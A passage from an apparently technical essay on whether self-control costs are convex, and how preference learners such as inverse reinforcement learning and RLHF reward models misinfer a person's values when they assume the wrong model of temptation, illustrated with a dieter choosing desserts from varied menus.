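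There was also some sign that self-control took effort. About 52% of people without access to the story answered every prompt correctly, compared with 32% of those with a free choice. This difference was only marginally significant after Toussaert adjusted for people's rankings, and the study was too small to measure it well. Danzer and Zeidler likewise found in their canteen experiment that people who exert self-control take up commitment.

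None of this shows whether self-control costs are convex, because the story involved a single temptation, and a linear cost and a convex cost that are equal for that temptation predict the same behaviour.

There is much less evidence on curvature. Huseynov and colleagues come closest to testing it directly. They found that a larger calorie difference between two options weakens the effect of calorie labels. An earlier abstract, *Convex self-control cost and Calorie Information*, reports that the pattern appeared mainly in one kind of menu. Calories are also a poor measure of temptation, as participants' ratings showed, so a cost convex in calories need not be convex in temptation.

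*Temptation and commitment in the laboratory* looks at a different kind of rising cost. Participants faced a tempting option repeatedly and could pay to remove it. Most of those who paid or gave in did so at the first opportunity, but some held out for a while. That delay is consistent with self-control becoming more costly the longer a person uses it. It doesn't show that resisting a larger temptation costs disproportionately more at a given moment, which is what the dieter's reversal depends on.

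Raio and Glimcher (2021) say that little is known about how to measure the costs of self-control or how those costs change with circumstances. The economics index IDEAS lists about 25 separate works that cite Noor and Takeoka's 2010 paper on convex costs. Nearly all appear from their titles to be theoretical. The clearest exceptions are the experiments by Toussaert and by Huseynov and colleagues, which measured temptation or people's wish to avoid it. Neither added a more tempting third option to see whether the choice between the first two would change.

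## How a learner could detect and correct the mistake

Designers never have a perfect model of the people a learner observes, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads the learner to infer slightly wrong values or useless ones. Computer scientists have studied this question for inverse reinforcement learning in general, but not for self-control costs.

### Inferring rewards from the wrong model of a person

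In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) model a person whose decision process turns a true reward function into behaviour. The learner assumes a different decision process and, with unlimited data, infers the reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under that assumption. Skalse and Abate count the assumption as robust if the best behaviour under the inferred rewards is always also the best under the true ones. A stricter standard also requires both reward functions to rank all other behaviour in the same order.

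The softmax model meets the first standard exactly when the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It meets the stricter standard only if she follows the softmax rule, though the learner can still be wrong about how noisy her choices are. A model that assumes perfect optimisation is not robust to any error.

These theorems cover any rule that maps rewards to behaviour, so they apply to the dieter if we treat each menu as a separate situation and commitment utility as the reward. If the dieter's self-control cost is φ(d) = d² and choices follow the softmax rule with α = 1, the dieter takes the small dessert from the full menu 67% of the time, even though skipping dessert has the highest commitment utility. A softmax learner that ignores temptation therefore fails even the first standard.

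The definition also requires that the learner never see behaviour its model cannot produce. The dieter's reversal violates this requirement if each dessert must have the same reward on every menu. If rewards may vary with the menu, the learner can fit the choices on both evenings, but only by concluding that a small dessert becomes better than none when a large one is available.

In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of asking only whether there is one. They prove that no continuous model of behaviour is robust to arbitrary small changes in what the person does. A learner that assumes a slightly wrong discount rate can also make an error of about 0.5, meaning the inferred and true rewards are almost unrelated. They leave open whether hyperbolic discounting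 leads to a similar result.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a case in which a tiny error in the model ruins the inference, but only when the person's behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Their main theorem shows that if the logarithm of each choice probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most a constant times the average divergence between the assumed and actual choice probabilities.

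They tested this on simulated people who were shortsighted or had false beliefs about how the world works. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and trained a policy to imitate them. As the learner's model came closer to that policy, the error in the inferred reward fell. The experiments are relevant to self-control costs only by analogy, but the theorem applies to the noisy dieter if the possible utilities are bounded.

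Both conclusions can be right in the dieter example. Suppose a learner knows the temptation utilities, the noise and the cost of a gap of 1, and infers commitment utilities from full-menu frequencies. The true difference in commitment utility between skipping dessert and eating the small one is 2. The learner infers a difference of 0 if it assumes linear costs, 0.83 if it assumes φ(d) = d^1.5, and 1.73 if it assumes φ(d) = d^1.9. The error shrinks steadily as the assumed exponent rises, as Hong and colleagues would expect. But if the true difference were only 0.1, the learner that assumed d^1.9 would infer −0.17 and get the order wrong. Skalse and Abate's measure depends on how rewards rank behaviour, and a small error can reverse a ranking when two options are nearly tied.

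### What newer reward models can represent

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes other assumptions about people. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error for a demonstrator whose behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one. This includes someone who is noisier than the learner assumes, because the extra noise only rescales the rewards, but not the dieter, whose choices from the two menus don't fit any fixed reward for each dessert.

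*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the assumed reliability of a person's feedback vary with the responses being judged. This would help a learner discount unreliable answers, but it could not reproduce the dieter's reversal, because lowering α to zero makes two options equally likely to be chosen without ever reversing which is more likely.

Collecting choices from larger menus doesn't help by itself either. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) extends language-model training from pairs to larger sets of responses, but it assumes that one reward per response is enough to explain the choices. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) allow the random parts of people's utilities to be correlated, so that someone who likes one answer may also tend to like similar ones. They prove that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal these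 correlations. For instance, if all options are equally good on average, each option in a pair is chosen half the time, whatever the correlations are. The correlations can be recovered if people choose the best of three options instead.

The lesson about which menus to show probably carries over to self-control, but Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' model does not. It assumes that each person picks the option with the highest utility and that adding an option does not change the utilities of the others. Under these assumptions, a new option can never increase an old one's share of choices, but adding the large dessert raises the small dessert's share of the noisy dieter's choices from 27% to 67%.

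Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, let an option's utility depend on what else is on the menu. They add to its intrinsic utility a term for each other option present, another for each pair of other options, and so on. Their neural network computes these effects from the options' features. Each added layer can bring one more option into an interaction, so the designer can limit how many options interact by limiting the number of layers. The network predicted choices as well as or better than leading alternatives. Zhang and colleagues mention aligning language models as a possible use, but they did not test the network on temptation.

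The dieter's utilities, net of self-control costs, have a simple form in these terms:

| Option | Intrinsic utility | Effect of small | Effect of large | Extra effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −1 | −4 | +1 |
| Small | 2 | | −1 | |

Zhang and colleagues describe the compromise effect as a bonus that a middle option receives when both extremes are present. The dieter chooses the small dessert without any such bonus, because the large dessert lowers the utility of having none by 4 and that of the small dessert by only 1. The +1 removes the small dessert's own effect when the large one is available, since only the strongest temptation counts. A network restricted to effects of single options would not capture this. If it learned from menus of two, it would predict that the self-control cost of resisting 14 equally tempting snacks is 14 times that of resisting one.

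A network that predicts every reversal might still not reveal what the dieter values. Under the softmax rule, adding the same amount to the utility of every option on a menu changes no probabilities, and people choose an option with certainty when it is the only one, whatever its utility. The intrinsic utilities in the table are the utilities on one-option menus, so choices cannot determine them without further assumptions. The network's flexibility also means there can be far more to estimate. A self-control model needs two numbers per item and a cost curve, but with a slate of 15 items, the network has 16,384 possible terms for each item, one for every combination of the other 14.

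### Adding and removing a temptation

The simplest check is to offer the same options with and without a more tempting one. Suppose a person consistently chooses no dessert from the shorter menu but the small dessert from the longer one. Fixed scores for the options cannot explain both choices, so a linear-cost learner should reject its model rather than average the two choices.

With noisy choices, the learner has to compare frequencies. The dieter's odds are 2.7 to 1 in favour of no dessert without the large one and 2.7 to 1 in favour of the small dessert with it. As before, let a be the temptation gap between the good and middle options and b the gap between the middle and most tempting ones. Under the softmax rule, adding the most tempting option reduces the logarithm of the odds by

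α[φ(a + b) − φ(a) − φ(b)].

The expression in brackets is the width of the reversal window, which is zero for linear costs and 2 for the dieter. By the usual large-sample formula, about 21 evenings with each menu would give an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the 5% significance level.

The same comparison can detect costs too gently curved to reverse the usual choice. With φ(d) = d^1.5, the dieter would still skip dessert most often on both menus, but the odds would fall from 2.7 to about 1.2. Detecting that drop would take roughly 107 evenings with each menu.

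The choice of middle option also affects how much data the learner needs. For a given distance between the least and most tempting options, the window is widest when the middle one is halfway between them in temptation. If the most tempting option is too strong, the person will usually choose it, and the learner will see few choices between the other two.

The learner should choose the menu at random each evening. Otherwise, a restaurant might offer large desserts mainly when people already crave them. Changing the menu once, in March, would be little better, because tastes can change with the season or with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling imperfect people assume that the way people choose stays fixed over time. Existing records can still suggest which menu effects to test. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects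 in Discrete Choice* (2020) extracts such effects from large datasets and proposes using them to motivate controlled experiments.

Common ways of cleaning data could remove the evidence a learner needs to detect the mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared judgments of harmful content from more and less consistent annotators, and found that using only the more consistent half changed the majority label for 17 prompts. Dropping inconsistent people may be sensible if they answer carelessly, but dropping everyone whose choices reverse between menus would also remove the dieter and keep people whose choices happened to fit the linear model.

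### Adding up the costs of smaller steps

A second check uses choices between menus and does not require the learner to know how tempting any option is. The temptation gap between none and large equals the gap between none and small plus the gap between small and large. Under linear costs, self-control costs must add up in the same way.

The learner can measure each menu's value by asking the dieter in the morning to compare the menu with a binding order. The order is for a lottery that delivers no dessert with probability q and a large dessert otherwise. The probability q at which the dieter is indifferent measures the menu's value in units that do not depend on the learner's scale. In these units, a binding order for no dessert is worth 100%, and one for the small dessert is worth 60%.

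| Menu | Option taken | Value of that option if ordered ahead | Value of the menu | Self-control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, small | None | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| Small, large | Small | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| None, large | None | 100% | 20% | 80 points |

Twenty points correspond to one unit of utility, so refusing the large dessert in favour of none costs 4 units, while the two smaller steps cost 1 each. If costs were linear, going from the large dessert to none would cost 2, the sum of the smaller steps. The learner can therefore reject linear costs, even though a linear model with κ = 1 would fit all three choices.

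This check follows from a condition that Noor and Takeoka call self-control linearity, under which a mixture of two menus where the person resists temptation is worth exactly the average of the two. The cost of an average gap then equals the average of the costs. Because the cost is zero when there is no gap, it must be proportional to the gap, so the costs of smaller steps add up to the cost of the full gap. Conversely, a continuous cost that adds up for all gaps is linear. Checking additivity is easier than testing the condition directly because the dieter never has to imagine resisting a lottery over desserts.

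If the costs of the two smaller steps add up to the cost of the larger one, that doesn't establish linearity, because the curve might bend only at larger gaps. The learner can measure the two smaller costs exactly only if the dieter resists in both steps. If the dieter gives in to the large dessert when the alternative is none, the learner gets only a lower bound on the cost of resisting it, but that is enough to reject linearity if the bound exceeds the sum of the two smaller costs.

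The more serious limit is that the method measures the costs people expect. Noor and Takeoka's theory assumes that people foresee their temptations and how they will respond. Suppose the dieter's costs are quadratic but she expects them to be linear, with κ = 1. Her morning answers then imply costs of 1, 1 and 2, which add up, yet she will compromise when the large dessert arrives. Comparing the two checks would expose this mistake. If the costs add up in the morning but the choice reverses at the table, either the person misjudges her self-control or the reversal has another cause.

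Menu questions have an ethical advantage over the first check, which harms the dieter it is meant to help. Each evening with the large dessert lowers the menu's value to the dieter from 3 to 1. A learner could instead ask many questions about menus and carry out only one answer, chosen at random, which would give the dieter a reason to answer all of them honestly.

### Fitting the curve

If the checks reject linear costs, the designer can replace them with

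φ(d) = κd^ρ,

where ρ = 1 gives linear costs and ρ = 2 with κ = 1 gives the dieter's true cost. Suppose the learner knows the commitment and temptation utilities. The dieter skips the small dessert when it is the only one if κ is below 2. On the full menu, the small dessert beats none if κ(2^ρ − 1) is above 2. With κ = 1, this requires 2^ρ to exceed 3, so ρ must be above log₂3, or about 1.58.

The reversal alone sets no upper limit. The dieter's choice of none over large adds one, because it requires κ2^ρ to be below 5.

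| κ | Lowest ρ that allows the reversal | Highest ρ that allows none over large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.32 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 1.9 | 1.04 | 1.40 |

The costs measured from menu choices are much more informative. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two smaller steps and c₃ is the cost of the large one, then

c₁^(1/ρ) + c₂^(1/ρ) = c₃^(1/ρ),

because each term is proportional to a temptation gap. For the dieter this becomes 1 + 1 = 4^(1/ρ), so ρ = 2. The learner needs no separate measure of temptation, and the answer is the same in units of utility or percentage points. It does depend on the assumption that the cost is a power of the gap. The two-piece cost curve in the rental-car example is not, so the fitted ρ would change with the cars the learner compared.

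A learner that sees only choices at the table has more trouble. From a single menu, it can fit any curve perfectly by adjusting the commitment utilities to compensate. The dieter's usual choices from the three pairs fit linear costs, and only their frequencies reveal curvature. Even if the learner also knows the temptation utilities and that α = 1, those frequencies establish only that

κ(2^ρ − 2) = 2.

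Adding frequencies from the full menu tests whether the self-control model holds there, but under that model it gives the same equation again. Many pairs of κ and ρ satisfy it, and they imply different values:

| κ | ρ | Inferred advantage of none over small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.58 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 5 |

All four rows predict the same choices at the table. Allowing a curved cost removes the contradiction in the data but doesn't show how much the dieter values skipping dessert. To find that out, the learner needs choices made without temptation, such as orders placed a day ahead. If those orders show an advantage of 2, only the second row fits.

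Even then, estimating ρ takes far more data than detecting curvature. Suppose the learner knows that the two temptation gaps are equal and combines orders placed ahead, choices between none and small, and choices from the full menu. It would need roughly 190 observations of each to estimate ρ to within about 0.5 with 95% confidence. A platform might reach that number by assuming that many users share the same ρ, but it would then have to check that they do.

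### One flexible model or several rival ones

A learner with a free ρ can also fit reversals that have nothing to do with self-control. For example, a diner may skip a small dessert when it is the only one on the menu, because the portion might be large, but order it after seeing a larger one and concluding that the small one is modest. If the learner sets κ at 1 and fits ρ together with the commitment utilities, it finds a ρ above 1 and infers that skipping dessert beats the small dessert by more than 1 in commitment utility. An assistant using this estimate would order nothing for someone who wants the small dessert. The linear-cost learner, trained only on full-menu evenings, might have correctly ordered the small dessert.

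An assistant could instead keep several models and assign a probability to each. One might assume convex self-control costs, another that diners learn from the menu, and a third that they avoid extremes. Suppose skipping dessert gives 2 more units of commitment utility than the small dessert under the first model, and 1 less under the other two. An assistant that maximises expected commitment utility would skip dessert only if it gave the convex-cost model a probability above one third. If the probability was close to one third, it could ask the diner.

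Even a learner that keeps several models cannot discover a person's decision process from choices alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer a person's rewards and her behaviour model together. The designer must add prior assumptions or other data. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. They also report Lawrence Chan and colleagues' finding that a learner that knows which kind of irrationality a person has can sometimes infer her rewards better than it could from a perfectly rational person. A designer who has good evidence of convex costs may therefore benefit from modelling them, but one who confidently assumes the wrong bias would not get this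 benefit.

Fitting ρ requires many observations of the same kind, because the learner has to estimate small differences in frequency. Choosing between two sharply different models can require far fewer. If the quadratic model and the best model with fixed scores start at equal odds, and the noisy dieter's evenings are split equally between the two menus, the odds would reach 19 to 1 in favor of the quadratic model after about 28 evenings on average.

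But the learner cannot distinguish convex costs from a rival explanation that predicts the same reversal, however many of those evenings it observes. It needs a situation in which the two explanations predict different choices. If the dieter and the diner both order from the full menu a day ahead, the dieter orders nothing and the diner orders the small dessert, so one such order could be more informative than a hundred further evenings. Current methods for choosing questions would not find this test if they considered only pairs of options. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025), for example, selects informative pairs on the assumption that each option has one fixed score.

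A designer could therefore start with several models, vary the menus and the time of ordering to rule out as many models as possible, and fit ρ only if convex costs remain likely. This takes more planning than fitting one flexible curve to existing records. It also requires a platform to record every item it showed, including those nobody chose.
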